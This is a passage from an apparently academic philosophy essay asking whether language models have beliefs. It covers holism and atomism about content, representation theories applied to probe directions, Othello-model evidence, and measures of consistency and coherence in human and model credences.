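The case supports the richness requirement but doesn't show that beliefs need to be mostly consistent or mostly true. Mrs T doesn't contradict herself, since she says "I don't know" rather than guessing, and what she says about McKinley is true. So a state can be true and conflict with nothing else in a person's mind and still not be a belief, in most people's judgement. To test for consistency, Stich would have needed a patient with hundreds of beliefs about death and murder in complete disorder, who says that the dead never return and then asks when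 McKinley will be back. A test for truth would have required a patient whose beliefs about assassination were orderly but almost all false.

The case is limited evidence even for richness. Stich warns that intuitions about what someone believes shift with how a question is framed, and says he would be very uncomfortable resting his argument on them alone. He also asks only about the end of the illness, so the case doesn't show how much Mrs T had to forget before she lost the belief. And someone could accept the popular verdict but say that Mrs T still has a state with the content that McKinley was assassinated and just no longer understands it well enough to believe it. A background would then be necessary for belief but not for content.

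### Some other beliefs, particular ones, or all of them

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the main arguments for holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). They begin with properties that nothing can have alone, which they call "anatomistic". As Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, explains, being a letter of an alphabet is such a property, because a mark is a letter only if it belongs to a system with other letters. Having content might be a property of this kind. But the claim that a belief needs other beliefs can mean at least three things:

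1. Nobody can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without having *some* other beliefs.
2. There are *particular* other beliefs, such as that Paris is a city, without which nobody can believe that the tower is in Paris.
3. What someone believes about the tower depends on *every* other belief she has.

Fodor and Lepore's main logical point is that a belief could require some other beliefs without requiring any particular ones. A tennis player needs an opponent, but there is no one person whom every tennis player needs. Similarly, a pilot and a historian of ironwork could both believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, although the pilot knows little about iron and the historian knows little about the city. Even if a belief did require particular others, it wouldn't follow that it required all the others.

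This criticism barely weakens the richness requirement. Davidson gave no fixed list of the beliefs about trees that the dog would need, so he can accept that a believer needs many related beliefs but no particular ones. The criticism does matter for testing language models, because if no particular belief is necessary, a model can fail any single question about Paris and still have the belief about the tower.

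Davidson stressed that interpreters have to work out a person's beliefs together, but this doesn't show that the contents of those beliefs depend on one another. Ludwig points out that astronomers also have to compare whole theories of comets, and nobody concludes that one comet's nature depends on other comets.

Holists have a separate argument that all the inferences a person makes with a word are part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out its two premises, that some of these inferences are part of the word's meaning and that if some are, all are. The usual defence of the second premise is that nobody can draw a principled line between the inferences that belong to the meaning and those that don't. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to belong, unlike the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment". But separating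 them apparently requires distinguishing claims that are true by meaning alone from claims that also depend on how the world is, and W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that this distinction is confused.

Block (1998), in *Holism*, calls it fallacious to argue that all inferences help to fix a content because no principled line separates those that do from those that don't. There is no principled line between bald men and men who aren't bald either, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Some inferences may clearly help to fix a content and others clearly not, with unclear cases between them. Block still thinks the argument raises a real difficulty. If an inference must be true by meaning alone to fix a content, and no inference is, then no inferences fix content. He therefore questions that requirement.

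Molecularism is the position between atomism, on which each content is independent of all the others, and holism. Molecularists hold that a small group of inferences fixes each content. Michael Devitt defends a version of this view under the name "semantic localism". Christopher Peacocke proposed that the inferences that fix a content are the ones a thinker finds "primitively compelling" (roughly, compelling without any further reason). The clearest example is the word "and". Anyone who understands it finds it compelling to infer "*p*" from "*p* and *q*", and "*p* and *q*" from "*p*" and "*q*" separately. It is harder to say which inferences would fix the content of a belief about the Eiffel Tower. Perhaps the inference from "it is in Paris" to "it is not in Rome" helps fix it, while the inference to "it is crowded in August" doesn't. Yen (2017) argues that molecularists still need a principled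 difference in kind between inferences that fix content and those that don't, so on her view Block's comparison with baldness isn't enough.

Block also reports a proposal by David Lewis that avoids listing necessary inferences. If three inferences are closely linked to a word, a thinker has the concept when she accepts at least two of them. Two people who share the concept must then agree on at least one of the three. With ten inferences and a threshold of six, they must agree on at least two (6 + 6 − 10 = 2). This standard suits the pilot and the historian, and researchers could apply it to a language model by requiring most of a set of related answers rather than any particular one. However, Block points out that looser definitions are more likely to fit more than one concept.

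### Giving a state its content by itself

Atomists reject the holists' first premise. They say a state gets its content from its relation to something in the world, and that no inferences are part of that content. Fodor accepted the consequence that there could be a "punctate" mind, with exactly one belief. The main atomist theories explain the relation between a state and the world in terms of information, biological function or a pattern of dependence among causes.

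Suppose a researcher has found a *direction* in a neural network's activations. A direction is a list of coefficients, like the *w* of a probe, that turns the activations into a single number. This number is high when the network processes passages about the Eiffel Tower and low for almost everything else. The researcher wants to say that a high value represents the tower.

Fred Dretske explained content in terms of information. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise his definition, a state carries the information that *p* if and only if, given suitable background conditions,

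P(*p* | the state occurs) = 1.

Suppose the value was high for 1,000 passages in the training text, 990 about the Eiffel Tower and 10 about Blackpool Tower, an English imitation of it. A passage with a high value then has a 0.99 probability of being about the Eiffel Tower, so the state doesn't carry the information that the passage is about the Eiffel Tower. It does carry the information that the passage is about either the Eiffel Tower or Blackpool Tower, since that has probability 1. But if this is its content, the model makes no mistake when it responds to Blackpool Tower as it does to the Eiffel Tower. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

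Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it carried information about when the subject finished learning to use it. Later responses to other things count as errors. The end of learning is easier to identify for a network than for a child, because engineers decide when to stop training it. But the solution doesn't help here, because the training text included the Blackpool passages. Some theorists require only that a state make *p* more probable for it to carry the information that *p*. The state would then carry information about the Eiffel Tower, but also about Paris, ironwork and queues of tourists, because a high value makes all of them more probable.

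On the teleosemantic theories of Ruth Millikan and others, what a state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it, and evolution usually determines that function. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Karen Neander holds that the states represent objects of that kind, because responding to them helped toads catch flies. But the toads survived because they ate the flies, so one could also argue that the states represent flies.

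Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to the parts of a network much as natural selection gives them to the parts of an organism, since weights that reduce prediction errors tend to persist. Training adjusts weights specifically to reduce errors, whereas mutations are random, but they think this difference doesn't matter. If they are right, the function of the researcher's direction is whatever it did to reduce errors. It may have done this by keeping track of a tower in Paris, or by marking passages in which words such as "Paris", "iron" and "Seine" are likely to come next. Because training measures only how well the model predicts words, both descriptions explain equally well why the direction persisted.

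Fodor's own theory appeals to asymmetric dependence. A person's concept ZEBRA responds to zebras, and sometimes also to cleverly painted mules. According to Fodor, the concept represents zebras because it responds to painted mules only because it responds to zebras, and not the other way round. Researchers could test something like this on a network. They could retrain the model without the Blackpool passages to see whether the direction still responded to the Eiffel Tower, then retrain it without the Eiffel Tower passages to see whether it still responded to Blackpool Tower. If the response to Blackpool Tower depended on the response to the Eiffel Tower, but not the reverse, Fodor's theory would exclude Blackpool Tower from the content.

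It is harder to determine from Fodor's theory whether the direction represents the tower or its name. A text-only model responds to the tower only through the words people use for it. If the direction stopped responding to the words "Eiffel Tower", it would also stop responding to the tower. But if people had always used those words for a bridge in Lisbon, the direction could still respond to the words and would have no connection with the tower. So the link with the tower depends on the link with the words, and not the reverse. On a straightforward application of Fodor's theory, the direction would therefore represent the words "Eiffel Tower" rather than the tower.

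One could answer that the direction isn't tied to particular words. Goldstein and Levinstein report research on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. If the researcher's direction also responded to French and Chinese passages about the tower, and to descriptions that never name it, the tower would be the most obvious thing they had in common. But a model that can recognise the tower from a description must represent other things, such as iron, height and Paris. An atomist can accept this and say that the other representations only help to connect the direction with the tower and are not part of what it means. On this view, each representation has its content independently of the rest, even though a network with only one representation might be impossible in practice.

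Some contents are hard for any of these theories to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that causal theories seem ill suited to words like "big", "of" and "unless". A direction along which activations are high for true sentences and low for false ones poses a similar problem, because truth isn't an object that a writer might have seen and described.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

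Goldstein and Levinstein don't choose among theories of representation. They take five conditions from the leading ones and argue that language models satisfy each:

| Condition on internal states | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| They carry information about the world | Probes recover the state of a game board from a model's activations |
| They affect what the system does | Changing those activations changes the moves the model predicts |
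| They work together as in ordinary reasoning | A model combines separately stored facts to answer a question |
| Their structure matches the structure of what they represent | Relations among a model's colour terms resemble relations among colours |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps weights that reduce prediction errors |

Their main example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Each move was just the name of a square, such as F5 or D6, and the model received no description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

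This result alone doesn't show that the model represents the board. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its training and computed the board from the moves. So the researchers changed the activations to match a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the new board, which suggests that the model uses the information the probe found.

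Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss experiments by Patel and Pavlick on the language model GPT-3. Patel and Pavlick gave it grids of 0s with a single 1, along with a few examples of how to describe the position of the 1. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could correctly describe positions to the south and west. Similarly, after examples that matched shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could find codes for shades of blue. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and how colours do, so it needed only a few examples to connect all the directions to the grids and the colours to their codes.

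Davidson doubted that a machine could mean anything by "dog" if it had never had contact with dogs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection by arguing that causal chains can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text affects the model's activations. They add that a representation need not be caused by what it represents. For example, a falling barometer indicates a storm because low air pressure causes both.

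Their argument makes a good case that language models have representations. It is less useful for finding out what a particular state represents, because a state can carry information, affect behaviour and have a history of selection without any of this settling whether it represents a tower or the words for it. They acknowledge that matching structure alone doesn't settle this either, because several sets of things in the world can have the same structure. A state on its own also can't meet two of their five conditions, since it has no structure of relations to match against the world and can't take part in reasoning without other states. The evidence therefore fits the view that representations come in groups at least as well as it fits atomism.

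Goldstein and Levinstein are also cautious about the evidence. Other researchers found that the Othello model relies partly on a large collection of narrow rules, and that models which perform well can have incoherent internal maps. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the conditions come in degrees, so that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them slightly, and language models much more. They consider it an open question whether language models also have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

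### Whether two believers can share a belief

If what someone believes about the Eiffel Tower depends on everything else she believes, nobody with a different opinion about anything can believe the same. Ludwig states the consequence precisely. Let Q(*t*) be the set of all of a person's thoughts at time *t*. Then a thought she has at one time can be the same as a thought she has at another time *t*′ only if

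Q(*t*) = Q(*t*′).

Learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle zoo would thus replace every thought she had. Two people could never disagree about whether the tower was in Paris, because they would be talking about different things. Psychologists couldn't generalise about people who believe they are in danger, because no two people would share that belief. Likewise, "both models believe that the tower is in Paris" would be false of any two language models that differed at all.

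Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held such an extreme view, and he points out that the weaker claim that beliefs depend on *some* others doesn't have these consequences. Jackman (1999, *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*) argues that a content need not be unstable even if it depends on all the others. A student's final grade may depend on every answer in an exam, yet changing one answer usually leaves the grade the same. Contents could likewise depend on all of someone's beliefs and usually stay the same when one belief changes. Pessin (1995, *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*) concedes more to Fodor and Lepore. He accepts that holism has these problems in principle but thinks it can avoid them in practice.

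However, Block (1995) argues in *An Argument for Holism* that even ordinary learning changes content. His argument concerns *narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside a person's head. He imagines two boys, Bruce and Walter, who live in different parts of a country. The word "grug" means beer in Bruce's dialect and whiskey in Walter's. At age ten, the boys are internal duplicates, and they know only things like that grug is a brownish liquid that makes grown-ups act funny. Since nothing inside them differs, their words have the same narrow content.

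By the age of twelve, Bruce knows that the grug in his region is cheap and comes in cans, and Walter knows that the grug in his is expensive and comes in litre bottles. Each has also learned the other's dialect, so Bruce has two words with different narrow contents, one for the beer in his region and one for the whiskey in Walter's. His whiskey word has the same narrow content as Walter's own "grug", because the boys believe the same things about it apart from whose word it is. Bruce's own "grug" and Walter's own "grug" therefore now differ in narrow content. They had the same content when the boys were ten, so at least one has changed. Because the boys' situations are symmetrical, both have changed, even though the boys learned only the sort of thing one might read in a newspaper.

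Block concludes that if there is just one kind of narrow content, it is holistic. But if comparing two words in one mind requires a different kind of content from comparing words in two minds, he allows that holism may be true without threatening ordinary talk of agreement. The example fits neural networks well, since two copies of a model with the same weights really are internal duplicates. If researchers train one copy on text about beer and the other on text about whiskey, Block's argument suggests that the narrow contents of some of their states will differ.

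Holists can keep some general psychological laws even if no two people share a belief. In *Holism*, Block gives the example that anyone who wants a goal *g*, and believes that an action *a* is necessary for it, will try to do *a*. This law doesn't mention any particular goals or beliefs, so it applies to people who have different ones. But the law doesn't help a researcher who reports that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because she has to say which belief the model has.

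### Similar contents instead of identical ones

Many holists reply that people can agree without having identical beliefs. If a woman changes her mind about whether dogs make good pets, what she means by "dog" may change slightly, but what she rejects is still very similar to what she used to accept. Block supports this reply but concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are or how they relate. Fodor and Lepore raised a deeper objection. We would naturally say that two people's beliefs about cats are similar because they share most of their other beliefs about cats. But holists can't say that two people share any beliefs, so they need a measure of similarity that doesn't count shared ones.

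The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed to measure similarity of content geometrically. In a network with three internal units, every pattern of activation is a point in a three-dimensional space, and he held that a pattern's content depends on its position relative to other points. Fodor and Lepore replied that positions in two networks can't be compared unless the axes mean the same in both, and that this again presupposes identical contents. Two networks may also have different numbers of units.

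Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell suggested a solution in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), which Churchland had already adopted in his 1998 answer to Fodor and Lepore. They measured the distances between points within each network, rather than comparing positions across networks, and then calculated how well the two sets of distances correlated. Suppose one network has two units and places red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0) and blue at (3, 4). Another has three units and places the same colors at (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 6) and (0, 8, 6), respectively.

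| Distance between | Network with two units | Network with three units |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3 | 6 |
| Orange and blue | 4 | 8 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 10 |

No unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other, but every distance in the larger network is twice the distance in the smaller one, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks to classify colours, using different numerical codes for the colours and different numbers of internal units. The networks still developed similar patterns of distances.

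This answers the objection about axes, but distances don't show what the points represent. Three towns 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart have the same relative distances as the three colours. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they had given both networks the same colours. Similar distances are good evidence of similar content once researchers know what each pattern responds to, so holists need something besides geometry to connect the patterns with the world.

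Huh and colleagues later made similar comparisons with much larger models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). To test whether models trained on images and models trained on text come to represent the same things as similar, they compared the nearest neighbours of a picture in an image model with the nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. Better language models tended to match the image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that all the neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates strong alignment with some noise or large remaining differences. Their result supports a modest form of the reply from similarity, on which different models can have partly similar contents, but it doesn't show that any two of them share the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

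### Thoughts that a thinker must be able to have

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of richness in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his generality constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every other object *b* she can think about. Anyone who can think that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Colosseum is old can therefore think that the Eiffel Tower is old and that the Colosseum is in Paris. A thinker with concepts of 10 objects and 20 properties that could apply to them must be capable of 200 such thoughts.

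Evans requires only that she be able to have these thoughts, not that she believe any of them. Her beliefs don't have to be consistent or true, so she could accept on Monday that the tower is in Paris and deny it on Tuesday. But her thought about the tower can't be a single unit, with no separate ability to think about the tower or about being in Paris. Mrs T's answer may have become such a unit, since she could still produce the sentence about McKinley but had no idea what it would be for anyone else to be assassinated.

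Taken literally, Evans's constraint doesn't rule out Fodor's punctate mind. A thinker with a concept of only one object and one property could have only one thought, and would trivially satisfy the constraint. To rule this out, Evans also needs to claim that having a concept of a property involves knowing what it would be for various objects to have it. That claim is plausible for the property of being in Paris, since someone who could conceive only of the Eiffel Tower being there would hardly have the idea of a location.

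To apply the constraint to the researcher's direction, one would ask whether the model can combine what the direction represents with other representations. It should be able to process sentences that put the tower in Rome or the Colosseum in Paris, and to use the same representation of the tower whenever a sentence mentions it. Wrong answers don't necessarily show that the model fails the constraint. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails with "B is A". The model may be able to represent both but unable to derive one from the other, which would be a failure of inference rather than generality. A model that puts the tower in Paris or in Lyon depending on how the user phrases the question could also fully satisfy Evans's constraint, since it would have to represent the tower in both cities to give both answers.

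## How much inconsistency a believer can have

A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris in one conversation and in Lyon in the next may have the concepts needed for a belief about the tower but be too inconsistent to have one. Davidson required a believer's beliefs to be mostly consistent, but he did not specify how many exceptions to allow. Allowing none would be the simplest rule, but no human could meet it.

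### Why full consistency is too much to ask

The logician David Makinson published the paradox of the preface in 1965. Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 100 claims, each of which she has checked and believes. In the preface she apologises for the mistakes that surely remain, so she also believes that at least one of the claims is false. Her 101 beliefs can't all be true, yet it is hard to see which she should give up.

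Suppose also that her credence in each claim is 0.99 and that the claims are independent. Her credence that they are all true should then be

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so she should have credence 0.63 that the book contains a mistake. If it made 500 claims, that credence would be above 0.99, and she would be surer of the mistake than of any one claim. Her credences obey the axioms of probability throughout. Only her yes-or-no beliefs are inconsistent, and it takes all of them to produce the inconsistency. If she dropped any one of the 101, the other 100 could all be true. Someone could avoid the paradox by denying that she believes the claims outright, but if people believe only what they are certain of, they believe very little.

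Even a person who wanted to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs couldn't be sure they had succeeded. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) worked out how long the most straightforward test, a truth table, would take. The table lists every combination of true and false for a set of independent propositions, and a person's beliefs are consistent if they all come out true in at least one row. Three propositions need 8 rows, and *n* propositions need 2^*n*. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton and has been running for 20 billion years, somewhat longer than the universe has existed. It would have checked about 1.8 × 10^41 rows, which is about half the rows in a table for 138 propositions. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more propositions. Cherniak roughly estimated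 that a human mind contains three million items, including memories and skills.

Computers solve many large problems of this kind much faster with methods other than truth tables, although no known method is fast in every case. A cautious person might also be consistent without checking, by adopting few beliefs. So the calculation shows that nobody can guarantee consistency by going through the possibilities, but not that consistency is impossible.

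### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, had already proposed a weaker condition: a believer must eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise in her beliefs. He argued for it by ruling out the alternatives, which require either no consistency or perfect consistency. Suppose a woman who lives below a dam believes that it will break if it rains, and that it is raining. We expect her to leave. If her beliefs could contain any number of contradictions, we couldn't expect this, because she might also believe that the dam is safe and act on that instead. But if a single contradiction disqualified her as a believer, we couldn't predict anybody's behaviour from their beliefs, because everybody has some contradictory beliefs. It would also be irrational for her to try to remove every contradiction, since she has more urgent things to do.

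This argument is largely about what makes belief attributions useful, so it most directly supports the practical reading of the consistency requirement. Cherniak makes the constitutive claim that the condition is necessary for having beliefs at all, and that claim needs a further premise.

Cherniak also argues that Davidson requires too much consistency. Davidson wrote that we must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in a person, which fits the weaker condition. But he also doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by preferences that conflict like this. Davidson's argument still works if he gives up the stricter claim, because an interpreter can recognise one circle of preferences against a background of orderly ones.

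Daniel Dennett objected that any standard below perfection would be arbitrary. Cherniak answers that psychology can set the standard by showing which inferences are easy for a creature and which beliefs it calls to mind together. A man who is thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger the landlord and that he is playing it should conclude that the landlord will be angry. Missing this conclusion counts less against him if he hasn't put the two thoughts together.

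On this approach, the standard for a language model needn't match the human one. In the reversal curse, for example, some models that learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space couldn't say who the first woman in space was. A person who missed that inference would seem not to understand the sentence, but the inference may just be hard for a model trained to predict words from left to right. Such allowances may have a limit. *The Universality of Logic*, a reply to Cherniak, defends the view that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, so that no account of such a creature could class them as too difficult for it.

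### Measuring incoherence

Yes-or-no beliefs either contradict each other or don't, but credences can be incoherent by a little or a lot. Suppose a man has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't, although the probability axioms require the two to add up to 1. By his own estimate, 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and for one that pays 1 if it doesn't. If he buys both for 1.20, exactly one pays, so he loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If both his credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from him for 0.80, and he would have to pay out 1, again losing 0.20.

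A sensible person would notice that the bets guarantee a loss and refuse them. Defenders of the argument reply that the loss is only a sign of inconsistency in how the bettor values things. The two tickets together are certain to pay 1, but the bettor values them at 1 or at 1.20 depending on how someone describes them.

The guaranteed loss measures incoherence, but it doubles if the bets double. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld therefore proposed dividing the loss by the size of the bets. Julia Staffel and other philosophers have measured how far a person's credences lie from the nearest coherent ones. In the example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

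| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Guaranteed loss | Loss divided by total face value of tickets | Distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Davidson asks whether a believer is *mostly* consistent, so it matters how one combines the results for many propositions. Suppose a believer has coherent credences about 499 subjects, but has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker who can choose the bets will offer bets only about rain, so the believer's worst loss relative to the size of the bets is still 0.10. The average over all 500 subjects is 0.0002, which is closer to what Davidson is asking about. We can't use any such number to settle how much incoherence is too much for belief, but we can use it to compare a model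 with a person, or two versions of a model.

### Separate bodies of belief

A single number would not capture how some inconsistent beliefs are organized. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis reported that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been in overlapping fragments, each of which was consistent. One fragment included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were roughly parallel. He used different fragments in different situations and never used all his beliefs at once.

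The account explains why the mistake did so little harm. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if Lewis had been committed to whatever followed from the three beliefs together, he would have been committed to every claim. On his view he was not, because he never believed the three together. The year before, Cherniak had pointed to a similar source of inconsistency, noting that people tend to recall different subsets of their beliefs in different situations. Cherniak (1983) focused on human memory and argued that philosophers such as Quine had idealised it.

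Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have turned the idea into a theory of decision. To predict what someone will do, they argue, one must know both what information she has and which information she can use for which purpose. For example, she may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" and yet agree immediately that "dreamt" does. They represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. They require the person to be logically competent, and often to bring her fragments together by thinking, but not to see every consequence of what she believes.

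Davidson, who explained irrationality by divisions within the mind, could easily accept Lewis's case. Lewis's two fragments agreed on nearly all of their many beliefs about Princeton, streets and compass directions. This agreement lets an interpreter take "Nassau Street" to name the same street in both. If the fragments had shared no beliefs, she would have had to reinterpret Lewis's words each time he switched between them, and might have concluded that two different people were talking.

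Consistency within each fragment is not enough for Davidson, because even a chaotic set of beliefs meets that condition if each belief has its own fragment. A defender of fragmentation who allows one-belief fragments has in effect given up the consistency requirement. To keep it, she has to require the fragments to be few and large, so that each also meets the richness requirement, and she has to be able to say in advance which circumstances will activate which fragment.

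Researchers could test this on the model that places the tower sometimes in Paris and sometimes in Lyon. Suppose it seems to answer "Paris" to formal questions and "Lyon" to casual ones. Researchers could write new questions of both kinds and check whether the pattern holds, and whether related answers change along with the city. If so, they could report that when the questions are formal, the model believes the tower is in Paris. This is a more limited claim than saying the model believes it without qualification.

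### Between believing and not believing

On Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, a person believes something if they fit the stereotype for that belief closely enough. The stereotype includes dispositions to act, to draw conclusions and to feel certain things, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false. Someone who fits only part of the stereotype may be in between believing and not believing.

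One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But when she looks over a new class, the Black students never strike her as the bright ones, and a clever remark surprises her more when it comes from one of them. He thinks that there is no simple answer to whether she believes in equal intelligence, and that describing how she argues and how she reacts leaves nothing out. She defends her view with complete confidence, so she isn't just unsure, as someone with a credence of 0.5 would be.

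On a fragmentation account, Juliet might have one belief when she argues and a different one when she looks at her class. Schwitzgebel's account doesn't require her to have a definite belief in either situation. It suits a model whose answers vary without any recognisable trigger, because nobody has to work out where one fragment ends and another begins. It also makes the consistency requirement gradual. Each contradictory answer about the tower makes the model a slightly worse fit for the stereotype of believing that the tower is in Paris, but the belief doesn't disappear at any particular point.

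This gradual version supports a weaker claim than the one Davidson wanted. Juliet's mixed reactions about intelligence don't weaken her belief that Paris is in France. On Schwitzgebel's account, a belief depends on the dispositions in its own stereotype. Some of these involve other beliefs, but inconsistency on distant subjects doesn't weaken the belief unless it interferes with those dispositions.

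### Which models a norm of consistency applies to

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) separates the question of whether norms of consistency apply to a model from the question of whether the model meets them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply to her and she breaks them. The norms don't apply to a toaster, which is therefore "arational", or to a railway timetable, even if the timetable is perfectly consistent.

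Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that belief aims at truth. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. They then consider a model that has only been through the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Its internal states work as they should if they help to predict the next word. If a false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would not be defective. They conclude that these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. Nor does a norm of consistency apply to the states, since the text is full of contradictions and a model that learned it well might reproduce them.

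If human raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, the states that produce those answers acquire truth as part of their function and can become beliefs. Giving the network a camera might have the same effect. So might training it on true text, provided that someone selected the text because it was true and it wasn't true just by accident.

To apply a norm of probability as well, Hofweber and colleagues need to say what a model's credences are. They ask the model whether *p* is the case and compare the probabilities it gives to different replies:

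credence in *p* = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the model gives a total probability of 0.54 to "yes", "indeed" and similar replies, 0.06 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to replies that don't answer the question. Its credence is the probability of "yes" replies divided by the probability of all replies that answer the question, which is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. If the researcher then asks whether the tower is *not* in Paris, the same formula can give a result other than 0.1. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because they think a definition of credence should leave room for incoherent credences. They add that their definition captures only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it wouldn't work for a model that lies.

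They then argue from accuracy that a believer who aims at truth ought to have coherent credences. We can score credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, where 1 is true, 0 is false, and a lower score is better. The man with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way. James Joyce, an American philosopher, proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that score better in every possible case.

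The accuracy argument is the strongest part of their case. Their argument for logical consistency is weaker, because aiming at truth doesn't always favour consistency. The historian with 100 well-checked claims can expect about 99 of them to be true. She could make her beliefs consistent with her preface by giving up any one claim, but that claim is 99% likely to be true, so she would probably lose a truth and keep whatever errors she has. Aiming at truth does give her a reason not to believe both *p* and not-*p*, since one of them must be false, but it doesn't support a general ban on inconsistent sets of beliefs.

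Their view of models that have only learned to predict text also has a problem. They hold that a state doesn't have truth as its standard if its accuracy is merely useful for prediction. But human brains evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce, and accurate beliefs were useful for that. If usefulness for another end rules out belief in the model, they need to explain why it doesn't in people. Learning contradictory text doesn't require contradictory beliefs either. A scholar can accurately report that half her sources date a battle to May and half to June without believing both.

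Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning may make a model's states aim at the raters' opinions instead of the truth, because raters reward what they think is true. Their division between the two kinds of model is therefore less sharp than it appears.

Davidson held that a believer must actually be largely consistent, whereas Hofweber and colleagues require that a norm of consistency apply to it. Their argument allows that a truth-tuned model could have thoroughly contradictory beliefs and simply be very irrational. Davidson would say that such a model has no beliefs to criticise. It is also hard to tell from a contradiction alone what has gone wrong. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, the model may have failed to be rational or may have succeeded in learning contradictory text.

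### Whether next-word predictors must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that language models can't fully meet a norm of coherence because of how they choose words. The system outputs either the word the model makes most probable (greedy selection) or one drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

Suppose a researcher asks a model, in separate conversations, whether candidate A will win an election with several candidates, whether candidate B will win, and whether one of the two will win. The model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. With greedy selection it answers "no", "no" and "yes", which is inconsistent. As in the preface paradox, these inconsistent answers come from credences that are coherent, on the definition used by Hofweber and colleagues. Some philosophers hold that people may reasonably answer such questions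 by giving their best guess each time. Others hold that people should assert only what they know, which rules out giving all three answers because no one can know three things that can't all be true.

Goldstein next considers answers that are themselves probabilities. He imagines a model that divides its own probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are:

| | Model's probability for the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
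|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Model's answer** | | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **Weighted average** | | **21%** | **25%** | **46%** |

Each hypothesis is coherent, and each gives A a different probability. When the researcher asks how likely A is, the model answers "30%" because that answer has the highest probability, at 0.4. It answers "40%" for B for the same reason. But under two of the hypotheses, A or B is 30% likely, so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it instead of "70%". A person with the same uncertainty would take the weighted average for each question, and those averages are coherent (21% for A plus 25% for B equals 46% for A or B).

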